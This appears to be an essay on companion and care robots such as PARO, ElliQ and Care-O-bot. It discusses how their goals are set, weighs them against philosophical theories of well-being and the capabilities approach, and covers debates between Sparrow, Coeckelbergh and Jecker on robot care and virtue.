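# Social Robots and Human Flourishing: Setting Goals for Companion and Care Robots

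## What companion and care robots are, and what flourishing means

A social robot has a body and interacts with people through speech, gesture or other social cues. Some social robots live in the homes and care homes of people who are old, ill or lonely, and take part in their daily routines. A companion robot is a social robot used mainly for company, conversation or comfort. A care robot helps look after someone through physical assistance, monitoring, prompting or company. The categories overlap. For example, a talking robot that keeps a widower company and reminds him to take his pills is both a companion robot and a care robot.

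Researchers disagree about what counts as a robot. Nyholm (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, gives the usual definition of a robot as a machine with a body that uses sensors to take in information about its surroundings and actuators to respond, in order to perform a specified task. A robot vacuum cleaner meets this definition. For Nyholm, a social robot is one designed to interact with people in interpersonal ways. Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024), in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, add that the user must also perceive the machine as a social entity. Users don't always perceive a robot as its makers intended, since many sociable-looking prototypes fail to engage people and some owners name their vacuum cleaners. Neither account requires a human shape. Chatbots on a phone or computer fall outside the definition because they have no body, though people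 readily treat them as social partners too.

"Care" is the more contested word. In *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, the ethicists Sorell and Draper (2014) say that a thing has "presence" if being near it stops a person from feeling alone. A familiar cuddly toy, for example, will probably keep a child from feeling alone in a room that otherwise contains only a bed. They hold that a companion robot must have presence, but that presence falls well short of care in any substantial sense. The definition of a care robot above is based on how the robot is used, and leaves open whether what it provides counts as care.

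### Three robots

PARO is a therapeutic robot in the shape of a baby seal, mainly for people with dementia in care homes. It is 57 centimetres long, weighs 2.55 kilograms, and sits on a lap or a table. When someone talks to it, pats it or strokes it, it moves its flippers, tilts its head, blinks and makes seal-like noises. It can't crawl or hold a conversation. Takanori Shibata began work on it in 1993 at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), modelling it on animal-assisted therapy. According to AIST's *PARO Robots* (2019), sales in Japan started in 2005 and the US Food and Drug Administration certified the seal as a Class II medical device in 2009. Its entry in the American device register, AccessGUDID's *DEVICE*, lists many uses, including for pain, anxiety, depression, sleep, agitation and wandering.

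A session with PARO can be very simple. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) studied Japanese group homes where staff put one robot seal on the day-room table for every four or five participating residents, announced that PARO was there, and took it away an hour later.

ElliQ is a talking table-top companion for older people who live alone. It looks like a desk lamp with a touch screen beside it, has no face, and doesn't move from place to place. The Israeli company Intuition Robotics unveiled it in 2017 and began selling it in 2022. Unlike most voice assistants, it starts conversations itself. When its camera and microphone detect someone nearby, the software offers small talk, music, a game, a video call to a relative, a breathing exercise or a reminder. In *Forget Gen Z*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes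 a user, Anthony Niemiec, whose device greets him each morning, asks how he slept, and may suggest a workout. Broadbent and colleagues, two of whom work for the company, stress that ElliQ is a consumer product and is not meant to diagnose or treat anything. In their experience, it suits people who live alone and don't think of themselves as socially active, but some users found it annoying that the device started conversations.

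Care-O-bot is a home assistant on wheels, with arms in its more fully equipped versions, that can fetch and carry for a frail person. The Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation (IPA) in Stuttgart has developed it since the 1990s. In its product sheet for the third generation, *Care-O-bot® 3*, the institute says such a helper could let elderly or disabled people live independently at home for longer. ACCOMPANY, a research project funded by the European Union, adapted the robot for that use. Sorell and Draper, who were members of the project, write that programmers can set Care-O-bot to speak to the older person, learn a daily routine, give reminders, and summon help after a fall. They say only that it could "in principle" steady someone getting up from a chair.

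Of the three, Care-O-bot has the least settled use. Fraunhofer IPA's *Robots as multifunctional gentlemen* (2015) introduced the fourth generation, which is modular. A buyer can leave off the arms, replace a hand with a tray, or use the wheeled base alone as a serving trolley. The institute proposed it for airports and DIY stores as well as homes. A spin-off company, Mojin Robotics, set out to commercialise it, and Fraunhofer's *Mobile robotics with versatile applications* mentions work as a sales assistant and museum guide alongside patient care. *50 Jahre Robotik@IPA* (2023), also from Fraunhofer IPA, records a laboratory open day in 2023 at which engineers showed the robot finding door handles and opening doors. Physical help in the home remains a research subject elsewhere too. *Researchers present new Garmi* (2026), from the Technical University of Munich, shows engineers there testing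 a new robotic nursing assistant in the laboratory.

The makers of these robots describe their purposes differently. PARO, a medical device, is meant to relieve symptoms. ElliQ, a consumer product, is meant to reduce loneliness and keep people active. Care-O-bot, a research platform, is meant to prolong independence. These purposes all sound benign, but none of them settles what the robot should do at a given moment in someone's day.

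### Purpose, goal and objective

Turning a general account of how a robot could help someone into what it does on a given day takes several steps, so this report distinguishes purposes, goals and objectives. A purpose is what people want a robot for, stated in ordinary words. A goal is a particular result or activity that the robot is meant to bring about or support in a given setting. An objective is the rule or quantity the robot's software uses to select its actions.

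Suppose a woman buys a table-top robot for her father, who is eighty and lives alone. Her purpose is to help him stay well. The two of them agree on a more definite goal, a walk every day before lunch. A programmer then has to write an objective that a machine can execute. It might be a fixed rule to suggest a walk at eleven if the camera detects someone in the room and the forecast is dry, and to suggest it once more at half past eleven if he declines. Or it might be a score, with one point for every "yes" and software that learns which wording and which hour earn the most points.

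These can differ. The father may learn that a cheerful "yes" ends the prompting and stay in his chair, while the software still records a point. Or he may walk every day on a bad hip and give up the card game that used to get him out of the house, in which case the robot has met its goal but he is worse off. The programmer can fix the scoring in the first case, but in the second, only the father and his daughter can decide that a daily walk was the wrong goal.

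Roboticists working on robots that learn on their own make a similar distinction. *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (2025) defines a purpose as what the designer, the user, or both want from the robot. In *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, Baldassarre (2024) adds a layer of "desires" between purposes and goals. Desires are the robot's internal representations of what people want, and they hold across settings, while goals are particular states of a particular environment. His terms don't match the ones above exactly (his goals are narrower, for example), but the concern is the same, that what the robot does may differ from what the person wanted.

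In real robots, the levels can be far apart. Shibata designed PARO to learn which of its actions draw a favourable reaction, such as a stroke, and to repeat them. That rule doesn't refer to agitation, depression or dementia. The people who built and bought PARO hypothesise that a robot seal that gets residents to stroke it will also make them feel calmer. Outsiders can't examine ElliQ's rule. Broadbent and colleagues list some of its inputs, including the user's past behaviour, mood and preferences, but *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* points out that the software is proprietary and that it is unclear how the learning works.

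### Theories of well-being

"Staying well" was the vaguest phrase in the example, and philosophers have argued over it for a very long time. Well-being is how well a life goes for the person who lives it, on any theory of what that consists in. There are four main families of theory. They agree about most ordinary cases, since pain, loneliness and confusion are bad on all of them, and disagree about cases that matter a good deal for robots. Take a woman with stiff knees who would like a cup of tea. Her robot can bring it to her, or it can encourage her to come to the kitchen and make it with the robot's help. (The ACCOMPANY scenarios included both fetching for the user and prompting her to move between rooms.)

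Hedonism is the view that well-being consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. A hedonist would want the robot to make the user's life as enjoyable and free of distress as it can over time, and would choose whichever option about the tea leaves her feeling better in the long run. The standard objection is that, under hedonism, pleasure based on a mistake counts as much as any other. Many people feel that something is missing from the happiness of a resident with dementia who is happy because she believes the seal is alive, but a strict hedonist would disagree.

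Desire-satisfaction theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, whether or not getting it feels good. A robot built on this view would find out what its user wants and help bring that about. It would bring her tea in her chair if she asked for it, and leave her alone if she wanted that. But people want things out of ignorance, and they also adjust their desires to their circumstances. Someone who has had no visitors for years may stop wishing for any. Many defenders of the theory therefore count only the desires a person would have if she were well informed. This version is more plausible, but those desires are much harder for a machine or a family member to identify.

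Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as friendship, knowledge, health and achievement, are good for a person even if she neither wants nor enjoys them. On this view, a robot would protect and promote the items on the list, for instance by suggesting that a user call her sister when she hadn't thought of it. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele has proposed five domains that nearly any account of a good life would include, though he doesn't claim they are exhaustive: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, and close relationships. The difficulty with any list is explaining why it includes these items and not others, and that explanation needs to be good if a robot is going to act on the list in someone's home.

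Perfectionism offers one such explanation. It holds that the good life consists in developing and exercising the capacities characteristic of human beings, such as reasoning, practical skill and living with others. On this view, a robot should leave its user things to do and help her do them well, so perfectionism clearly favors the kitchen. The theory is harder to apply to people whose capacities are failing, including many of the people who hold PARO. A perfectionist can reply that what matters is exercising whatever capacities a person still has, but it is then harder to say how well that person's life is going compared with other people's.

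Aristotle's *eudaimonia* belongs with perfectionism, though it shares features with list theories and hedonism. He defines it as activity of the soul in accordance with excellence, or virtue, over a complete life, and he bases this definition on what is characteristic of human beings. English translators have often written "happiness", which is misleading because he doesn't mean a feeling and doesn't think one good day is enough. Like a list theorist, he thinks a good life needs certain goods, including friends and a reasonable supply of external goods. He also thinks the person living it will take pleasure in it, but he differs from hedonists in valuing that pleasure as part of living well rather than defining living well by it.

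"Flourishing" is the more recent translation of *eudaimonia*, and it means well-being in the sense of living and functioning well over time, not only feeling good. People use the term loosely. Positive psychologists who measure flourishing tend to combine pleasant emotion with psychological and social functioning, and so draw on several theories. Robot developers do much the same. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include the chief executive of Intuition Robotics, analyses ElliQ's code of ethics, which commits the company to the user's well-being and quality of life. The paper treats well-being and flourishing as synonyms, associates both with a good life as the older adult would define it, and mentions habits of virtue in the next sentence. The appeal to the user's own definition fits a desire theory, and the mention of virtue fits Aristotle's.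 These conflict only when a user's definition of a good life excludes the healthy behaviour that the robot encourages, which is not rare.

### What has to be decided

Anyone who builds, buys or pays for one of these robots has to decide, if only by default, whether it should aim at flourishing. They could instead choose a more modest goal, such as comfort, safety or medication taken on time, and leave the rest of the person's life to the person.

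If flourishing is the aim, it is unclear whether a robot's designers can define a good life in advance and keep that definition fixed. People disagree about what a good life is, and they revise their own ideas of it over time, sometimes because they have grown old or ill.

The people who could set a robot's goals include the designer, the user, the family, the clinician and whoever pays. For ElliQ in Washington State, the payers have included Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, since 2026. Berlinger and colleagues describe how ElliQ's users negotiate wellness goals with the robot. A family caregiver can suggest a goal, but it takes effect only once the user agrees to it. If the user has connected the robot to health professionals, they set some goals, such as medication instructions and appointment reminders.

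## Robots that support what a person is able to do and be

Mark Coeckelbergh's *Personal Robots, Appearance, and Human Good* (2009) made an early case for judging robots by what they contribute to a good life. Coeckelbergh, a philosopher, proposed that robot ethics focus on the experience of the people who live with robots. Much of the field at the time asked instead whether a robot could be conscious, be responsible for what it did, or be owed rights. People talk to some robots as though the machines had feelings, and he thought the effect on those people mattered more than what was going on inside the robot.

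Coeckelbergh also wanted robot ethics to shift its focus from what is right to what is good. Someone who asks only whether an action is right or wrong will mostly look for things that could go wrong, such as an injury. He also asked whether living with these robots would be good even if everything went right. A care robot could be safe, discreet and obedient and still leave its user with nothing to do all day. Drawing on Aristotle's tradition, he assumed that some things are good for everyone, though he thought there were many good ways to live. He used the capabilities approach to describe these shared goods.

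### Opportunities and satisfaction

The economist Amartya Sen developed the capabilities approach in the 1980s, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later wrote its best-known list of capabilities. Its two main claims, according to Robeyns and Byskov's *The Capability Approach* (2025), are that the freedom to achieve well-being is of primary moral importance and that well-being should be understood in terms of capabilities and functionings. A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as travelling or being well nourished. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be it. Suppose two care home residents both spend Sunday alone, one because she turned down an invitation and the other because she has nobody to invite her. They have the same functioning but different capabilities.

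One of Sen's two objections to the usual ways of judging how well people are doing was that people differ in what they can do with the same resources. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives the example of people with physical disabilities, who may need specific goods to get around. Likewise, giving every care home resident a tablet for video calls does little for a resident whose hands shake too much to use it.

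Sen also objected to treating satisfaction as proof of a good life. Take a woman who has lived in a care home for four years. In her first year, she asked the staff most weeks whether anyone was coming to see her. Her sister has since become too frail to travel, her son lives abroad and rings at Christmas, and she has stopped asking. On the home's yearly survey she ticks "very satisfied", and she means it. Philosophers call preferences like hers adaptive, meaning that she wants less because she has learned to expect less. Robeyns mentions Sen's own, starker examples of the contented slave and the oppressed housewife, whose contentment, Sen argued, doesn't show that they are leading good lives.

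A robot programmed to raise this woman's satisfaction would have almost nothing left to do. One programmed to give her whatever she asked for would do no better, since she no longer asks for company. On the capabilities approach, her situation is bad because she has no real chance to spend time with people she cares about, however satisfied she says she is.

Not all adaptation is like this. A man who can no longer climb hills and has come to prefer cards may have adjusted sensibly to something nobody can change, whereas somebody could arrange for the woman to talk to her sister. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* points out that the capability approach itself sometimes comes down to fulfilling desires, and adaptation can then distort it too. If the woman listed the opportunities that matter to her, she might leave out visits.

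One sensible response is to give her a real opportunity first and then ask what she prefers. If she can call her sister at the press of a button and still prefers the television, her preference is much better evidence of what she wants.

### Applying the approach to robots

Sen declined to give a fixed list of capabilities, but Nussbaum lists ten and holds that a life with dignity requires at least a threshold level of each. In *Health Care, Capabilities, and AI Assistive Technologies*, Coeckelbergh (2009) proposed using her list as criteria for good care. He thought the few principles that medical ethicists usually relied on, such as autonomy, consent and privacy, helped to rule out bad practices but gave little idea of what good care would be.

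For each capability, Coeckelbergh wanted the people involved to ask what it means in their particular case, whether the care supports it, and whether it supports it enough. These questions apply to nurses as well as robots, and the answers depend on the task. A lifting robot might do as much for a resident's health as two nurses but nothing for her attachments to other people. He therefore rejected any general claim that robots can or can't replace human carers.

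Coeckelbergh warned against applying the list of capabilities mechanically, because criteria drawn up in advance may be too remote from what happens between a person and a robot. He wanted to start from people's concrete experiences with robots and then discuss what the capabilities mean in those situations. Playing with a robot, for example, might develop someone's capability for play and also change what play is.

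Pearson and Borenstein (2013) apply the approach to design. They argue that designers guided by the central capabilities could help children with impairments flourish, for instance by building robots that help a child develop the capability to play. A designer working this way starts with something a person can't yet do and asks which obstacles a machine could remove. Their earlier work explored how robots might increase the freedom of both caregivers and the people they care for.

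Robots can limit what a person is able to do and be, as well as support it. Sharkey (2014), in *Robots and Human Dignity*, uses Nussbaum's list of capabilities to identify both effects in the care of older people. She suggests that a robot could improve frail people's self-respect by giving them more control over their surroundings, but could humiliate them by moving them without permission, as if they were objects.

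The bioethicist Nancy Jecker (2021), in *Sociable Robots for Later Life*, goes further and uses the approach to argue about what societies owe older people. She argues that respecting people's dignity requires reasonable efforts to support their central capabilities up to a minimum level. Future robots could be part of that effort for some older people who have no other way to stay above the minimum. She concludes that respecting their dignity may require reasonable efforts to give them access to such robots.

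Jecker imagines three robots. A "carebot" helps with washing, dressing, eating and moving about. A "friendbot" also provides company, and a "sexbot" adds physical intimacy. Her candidate for a carebot is Adolfo, a frail man of ninety-four in an Italian village whose daughter has taken a job and can no longer look after him as much. Li Wei, who is eighty-one, lives alone in Hong Kong and has become isolated since his wife died, so Jecker thinks he would benefit from a friendbot. She proposes a sexbot for Antonio, who is sixty-eight and has plenty of friends, because his wife has lost all interest in sex and he hasn't.

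The table summarises Nussbaum's list and shows which robots Jecker thinks would support the capabilities at risk in these three cases.

| Capability | Roughly, being able to | Robots in Jecker's three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Life | live a life of normal length that is worth living | carebot, friendbot, sexbot |
| Bodily health | be healthy, nourished and sheltered | carebot, friendbot, sexbot |
| Bodily integrity | move freely, be safe from assault, have sexual opportunities | carebot, sexbot |
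| Senses, imagination and thought | think, imagine, and enjoy and produce culture | sexbot |
| Emotions | form attachments to things and people | friendbot, sexbot |
| Practical reason | form a view of the good and plan one's own life | none |
| Affiliation | live with and toward others, and be treated as an equal | friendbot, sexbot |
| Other species | live with concern for animals, plants and nature | none |
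| Play | laugh, play and enjoy recreation | friendbot |
| Control over one's environment | take part in politics, hold property, work | carebot |

Jecker changes some of Nussbaum's definitions. For example, she extends the last capability to a person's immediate physical surroundings, which is why a carebot can support it. "None" means only that Jecker doesn't list the capability as at risk in any of the three cases. Practical reason still needs monitoring, because a robot that organises someone's whole day could weaken their ability to plan their own life while it supports their health.

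An advantage of Jecker's argument is that she only has to show that a robot would help bring Li Wei up to the minimum, not that it is the best possible company for him. But the argument depends heavily on there being no alternative. Jecker points out that ageing societies have fewer working-age adults to provide care, that many women who once did it unpaid now have jobs, and that migrant carers often suffer exploitation and leave gaps in care in their own countries. These are good reasons to expect a shortage of carers, but they don't show that better pay and working conditions couldn't reduce it.

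### What it takes to expand affiliation

Affiliation is the hardest capability for a companion robot to support, and the one its makers are most likely to claim it supports. Nussbaum defines it as being able to live with and toward other people, show concern for them and imagine their situation, and also as having the social basis for self-respect, which includes being treated as equal in worth to others. Jecker defines it as being able to live "for and in relation to others", and when she discusses Li Wei she speaks of living in relation to something outside oneself. A relationship with a robot alone could meet that last description, but it couldn't meet Nussbaum's definition.

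On Nussbaum's definition, the woman in the care home needs someone who wants to hear from her and a way to reach them. She also needs to be able to take part in a conversation despite poor hearing or a failing memory, and the people around her have to treat her as someone who matters.

A robot can help with some of this. It could place the call to her sister, turn up the sound, and remind her of the names of her sister's grandchildren. It could take her to the day room when other residents are there. If she doesn't feel like talking, it should drop the matter, because the aim is only to give her the opportunity.

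The robot could also talk to her. She might enjoy this, laugh more, and feel less alone, but if she is no better able to spend time with other people, the robot has imitated affiliation without expanding it. Whether a conversation expands affiliation can depend on what the robot does next. Suppose a robot like ElliQ asks her how she slept and she says her hip kept her awake. If the exchange ends there, no other person knows about her night. If the robot offers to ring her sister and she accepts, she can tell someone who may worry about her, and can ask how her sister slept.

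Talking to a robot could also be a step towards talking to people. Coeckelbergh accepts virtual experiences as a means of restoring real capabilities. A widower who has lost the habit of conversation might practise with a robot and then go back to his card club. The robot would then have helped him, even though it was never a friend. It is much harder to say that the robot helped if he practises for a year and never goes back.

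Designers also have to consider how the robot affects other people's behaviour. The woman's son may hear that she has a companion and ring less often. She would then have less opportunity for affiliation, and nothing in her conversations with the robot would show the loss.

People who might use these robots seem to want company from them as well as help in reaching others. *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, published in Bioethics Today, suggests that robots could connect people who have dementia or mild cognitive impairment with friends, family and support groups. In its pilot interviews with older adults and care partners, nearly everyone thought a carebot could be a valuable companion for managing loneliness, but many worried that it would use patronising language. A pilot study can't show that a robot would increase anyone's affiliation, but the worry about patronising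 language bears on the second part of Nussbaum's definition. A robot that talks to an old woman as if she were a child could undermine her self-respect even while it helps her make a call.

Jecker responds to this kind of doubt by arguing that some relationships are less reciprocal than others. People love infants and pets, and a nurse can care for an unconscious patient who gives nothing back. She thinks what ultimately matters is that care is expressed. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks only friendships between equals are worth having. But infants, pets and unconscious patients can fare well or badly, so there is someone to care for. As far as anyone knows, this isn't true of present-day robots.

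Companion robots can still be good for people in ways that don't depend on affiliation. The emotions entry on Nussbaum's list covers attachments to things as well as people, so a resident's fondness for PARO can count there, and a game of cards with a robot can count as play. A maker could honestly claim those benefits. On Nussbaum's view, though, these benefits don't make up for having nobody to talk to, because a person needs every capability on the list.

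### A nursing home without staff

In *Robots in aged care*, Sparrow (2015) imagines what aged care would be like if the engineers building robots for it succeeded. The residents live in a long, white, windowless building between two factories, where nobody from outside has set foot for five years. Screens in their rooms show famous parks and gardens. Beds lift them, wheelchairs drive them to the dining hall, and a machine like "a cross between an octopus and a car wash" bathes them. Doctors in an Indian call centre treat them through a robot, and relatives "visit" through another. The residents chat and laugh with their robot companions.

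Sparrow thinks real people would probably be miserable there. He imagines the residents as happy to address the strongest case for the robots, and concedes that they might be happier than in an ordinary home where the staff are overworked and sometimes rude. He still calls the imagined home a dystopia. Like Sen, he doubts that getting what one wants is enough for a good life, partly because of adaptive preferences, and he favours an objective list of goods.

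Sparrow's verdict rests on two of those goods, recognition and respect. A person has recognition when her social relations acknowledge her as a particular individual and a valued member of a community, and respect when they give her ends equal weight to other people's. Sparrow argues that both are relations between human beings, because machines have no inner life and can't enter into the emotional relationships that recognition and respect require. A robot might convince a resident that it recognises her, but he thinks her life would still go worse for lacking real recognition, even if she never noticed. He places recognition under affiliation on Nussbaum's list, so on his reading the building also fails by the standards of the capabilities approach.

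Sparrow's example leaves out the recognition residents could give one another. They eat in the same dining hall and could become friends and look out for each other. If they do, they receive recognition, and the wheelchairs that bring them to the same table have helped. Sparrow has a strong case that the carers don't recognise the residents, but a weaker case that nobody does.

Sparrow also expects three replies from roboticists. Many will point out that they want to keep people out of institutions, which was the purpose of Care-O-bot. He answers that robots work best in orderly, predictable places and that institutions can more easily afford them. ElliQ has since reached private homes, but it does none of the lifting and carrying he had in mind. He adds that even at home, someone who sees only robots is missing the same goods.

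The second reply is that robots will assist human carers without replacing them, which he calls naive. He argues that a human could meet any real need that a robot meets, and that care providers under pressure to cut costs will use a cheaper machine to save on wages. He also notes that people often justify care robots by citing a coming shortage of carers, which robots can ease only if they replace some human work. His prediction about institutions is based on economic pressures and the record of for-profit care providers in Australia, and it may not hold where regulations or contracts protect staffing levels.

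The third reply, for which Sparrow cites Borenstein and Pearson, is that robot care is much less troubling if people choose it. He admits this has some force, since someone who needs help with bathing, for example, may well prefer a machine to a stranger. But he thinks people can make choices that leave them worse off, and that a choice between a robot and no help at all is a poor guide to what anyone wants. If a society spends its money on robots instead of on carers' wages, older people will probably choose robots and adapt to them.

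He adds that designers decide which activities a robot makes easy, and that isolated older people usually have little say in those decisions. Pareto and Coeckelbergh (2024) make a related criticism in *Social Assistive Robotics*, arguing that robot ethics has focused too narrowly on the individual user and the robot. They use the concept of freedom to widen the assessment.

### The Care Experience Machine

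Coeckelbergh tests similar intuitions by adapting a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank. Coeckelbergh's "Care Experience Machine" would give patients the experience of receiving all the care they need, without any human involvement. He objects to plugging patients into it and thinks most people would too. That objection would be hard to explain if care were only a matter of how the patient feels.

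One explanation, from the capabilities approach, is that the machine doesn't restore the patient's capabilities. A patient who feels as though she is walking to the shops still can't walk. But the machine might also make her feel that she has her capabilities back, and then it is less obvious why they should have to be real. Coeckelbergh prefers to say that they must be, but he admits that this adds a requirement to the approach and leaves open whether anyone can justify it. He also thinks that the patient must experience having and using her capabilities.

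A common objection to companion robots is that they deceive people. Sparrow has long argued that robot pets and carers are imitations that may fool their users. Coeckelbergh replies that most people know a robot isn't human, even when they respond to it as if it were. In a later paper, *Care robots and the future of ICT-mediated elderly care*, he also questions the assumptions that deception in care is always wrong and that information technology necessarily puts older people in a "virtual" world cut off from the real one.

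His first reply works for users who understand what the robot is, but not for a resident with dementia who believes the seal is alive. On the capabilities approach, her mistake matters partly because it affects her practical reason, since she is deciding how to spend her time and affection based on a false belief. Someone would have to weigh that against the comfort she gets and against how much planning she can still do.

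But removing the deception wouldn't answer Sparrow's main argument. Even if every robot in his imagined nursing home regularly reminded the residents that it was a machine, the residents would still lack recognition from their carers.

Critics object that a robot doesn't really care about the person it looks after. Coeckelbergh's stronger reply is that human carers often don't show deep feeling either, because much of their work is routine, they have too many patients, and their profession expects some emotional distance. Anyone who rejects robots because they lack feeling would have to reject much existing human care too. Coeckelbergh also suggests that being treated like a thing by a machine is less degrading than being treated that way by a person. If robots took over routine tasks, nurses might have more time for the personal side of care.

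Sharkey gives examples of how bad human care can be. A hidden camera in one British care home filmed carers washing a woman with Alzheimer's disease without speaking to her, handling her roughly and slapping her. A man with dementia had 106 different carers in the year before his death. But Sharkey also cites a report by England's Care Quality Commission, which found that people received poor care in around 10% of cases and were treated with dignity and respect in around 90%. The inspectors weren't measuring deep feeling, so their figures don't refute Coeckelbergh, but they do suggest that most human care would meet a standard of dignity and respect.

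Sparrow accepts that human carers sometimes fail to give recognition and respect, but notes that people widely regard this as a moral failure. A manager can retrain a rough carer or hire more staff, but in his view a robot can never give recognition. Coeckelbergh's comparison shows that care from a robot may be no worse than the care a resident gets now, which matters a great deal to her. It doesn't show that her current care is good enough, and Coeckelbergh agrees that people who want a higher standard should perhaps change existing practices.

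### The premises each side needs

Sparrow and Coeckelbergh agree that a person can be content and still lack something important, so their dispute is about other premises. Sparrow's condemnation of the nursing home without staff depends on the claims that recognition and respect are essential parts of well-being and that only humans can provide them. An objection to a particular robot in an ordinary care home also depends on his economic prediction that the robot will reduce the residents' contact with people.

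Coeckelbergh's argument requires that a machine without feelings can support some real capabilities, which is easy to accept for mobility and much harder for affiliation. His defence of replacing human carers in some tasks also requires that existing care be a fair standard of comparison. His hope that nurses will have more time for patients depends on employers not cutting their hours.

Jecker has to show that the people she describes have no adequate human alternative. To argue that friendbots can be a source of affiliation, she also has to define affiliation in a way that doesn't require another person. Anyone who defends robot care because people choose it has to show that those people could also have chosen decent care from a person.

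The premise about contact with people is the easiest to check. Suppose a care home buys a lifting robot that saves each carer an hour per shift. If the carers spend that hour with residents, the residents get more human company, as Coeckelbergh hopes. If the manager cuts the hour from the rota instead, the residents get less, as Sparrow predicts, even if they like the robot.

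## Robots meant to improve character, friendship and caregiving

Two widowers each have a telephone, a card club within walking distance, and a brother who would like a call. One calls his brother on Sundays and asks about his garden, while the other calls only to complain, and sulks when he loses at cards. Aristotle, who thought of flourishing as activity in accordance with virtue, would say the first man is living better, even though both have the same capabilities. A virtue is a settled disposition to feel and act well, such as patience or generosity, and Aristotle thought people acquire virtues of character mainly through practice.

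This suggests a second way to design a robot to support flourishing. Its designers could try to help users become better people or give them a friend. They would also have to think about the nurses, daughters and husbands who look after people, because giving care can be part of a good life too.

### Virtuous robotics

In *Can Robots Make us Better Humans?*, Cappuccio, Sandoval and colleagues (2021) coined the term "virtuous robotics" for interaction with robots meant to help people reach a higher level of moral development. They contrast it with design based on the other two main kinds of ethical theory. Consequentialists judge actions by their results, and deontologists judge them by whether they fulfil duties. In an editorial, *Robotics Aids for Character Building* (2021), the same five researchers associate consequentialism with maximising practical and psychological advantages for users,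 and deontology with protecting human dignity. They think machines such as driverless cars require careful use of these theories, but that a social robot can also affect its user's character.

Suppose a man shouts at the woman who comes to clean. A robot designed only to benefit him might play music he likes to make him feel better. A robot designed around duties might be honest with him and keep any recording of the shouting private. The kind of robot Cappuccio has in mind would help him notice that he shouts when lunch is late and encourage him to try asking politely.

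Cappuccio and colleagues expect the change to come from repeated interactions with the robot in familiar situations, where the user recognises a bad habit and practises something better until it comes spontaneously. In the University of New South Wales article *To the future*, Cappuccio compares the technology to a mirror that makes people aware of what they are doing. He says a robot can also remind, coach and encourage them, but the user still has to make the moral choice.

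This makes the robot easier to build, because a robot that only prompts its user doesn't need a good character of its own. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) deals with the harder problem of giving an elder-care robot something like a good character, and points out that virtue ethics is too imprecise to turn easily into a program. A robot that only prompts still needs to recognise shouting and pick a moment when the man will listen.

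Aristotle adds that someone acts virtuously only if he chooses the act for its own sake and from a settled character, a condition designers could easily miss. If the man is polite only to avoid another reminder, he isn't yet patient, even though his manners have improved. One test would be to switch the robot off for a month and see whether he goes back to shouting. A robot that builds character should therefore prompt its user less over time, which is a problem for a company that measures success by how often people use its product.

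The researchers' own examples are modest. One is Kaspar, a child-sized humanoid that the University of Hertfordshire first built in 2005 for children with autism and learning difficulties. It says "that hurts" when a child hits it and "that feels good" when a child touches it gently. Velonaki, one of the five, stresses that Kaspar doesn't replace the therapist, the family or the school. The editorial also describes an experiment in which children picked up recycling habits by playing with a robot. Cappuccio suggests that robots could help adults with smoking, drinking and diet.

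Most of these examples concern children, who are still forming their characters, and none shows that an old person became more patient or generous. Sandoval told UNSW that social robots are "probably" the second-best way to cultivate virtue, after human interaction and ahead of phone apps. The only support the article gives is that he had tried exercise and meditation apps himself.

Cappuccio and colleagues warn that assistive technologies could damage relations between people if people misuse them or expect too much of them. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) reports that focus group participants thought a robot could be either a "mentor" that encourages patience and kindness in a child it helps with schoolwork, or a "corruptor" if users habitually treat it unkindly. An endlessly agreeable companion robot might also be harmful. If the second widower can complain to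 it all day without annoying it, he may enjoy talking to it but become even less pleasant for his brother to be around.

### Can people practise virtue on a robot?

Sparrow, who imagined the nursing home without staff, doubts that people can show virtue towards robots. In *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* (2020), he starts from a 2015 Boston Dynamics video in which a man kicks a robot dog to show how well it keeps its balance. Many viewers called this cruel, although the robot felt nothing. Sparrow agrees that cruelty to a robot can be real cruelty, because only a cruel person would enjoy "torturing" one. But he is not inclined to praise someone who pats a robot dog every day and takes it for walks.

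He gives two reasons for judging the cases differently. The first is that failure matters more to our judgement of good deeds than of bad ones. People think attempted murder is nearly as bad as murder, even if the attempt was hopeless, but they don't think a hopeless attempt to help is nearly as good as helping. A robot can't suffer or benefit, so cruelty and kindness to it both fail, but only the kindness loses much of its moral significance.

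The second reason is that every virtue requires practical wisdom, while vices don't. Aristotle thought of practical wisdom as understanding what is good for people and how to act on it in a particular situation. Someone who has it knows that kindness is for creatures that can benefit from it.

Sparrow allows one exception. If someone reasonably mistakes a robot for an animal or a person, being kind to it might be virtuous. He thinks today's robots could rarely fool anyone for more than a moment, but he doesn't discuss dementia. A resident with dementia who strokes PARO because she believes it is a cold, frightened animal can't help her mistake, and it would be harsh to say she isn't being kind.

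The editorial summarises Sparrow as holding that robots can't help people develop virtues, but his paper makes a narrower argument. He claims that practising kindness on a robot isn't itself kindness, and explicitly doesn't deny that the practice could make someone kind. A medical student who bandages a dummy isn't healing anyone, but she may be learning to. Sparrow leaves open whether habits formed with robots carry over to people, because researchers still disagree, after decades of debate, about whether violent media make people violent. He accepts that if the habits do carry over, there is a case for robots that encourage kindness and an equally good reason to worry about robots that people abuse.

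Cappuccio and colleagues' argument depends on habits carrying over from robots to people, at least for virtues such as generosity and compassion. It doesn't depend on this when a robot helps a man drink less, because he is exercising self-control in his own life when he turns down a second whisky at the robot's suggestion.

Coeckelbergh has challenged the asymmetry itself. According to *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Bartneck and colleagues, 2026), he replied that vice also requires practical wisdom, since someone who sets out to harm a robot has to know where it is vulnerable. This shows that a vicious person needs some skill, but practical wisdom also includes knowing what is worth doing, and the robot's attacker lacks that knowledge.

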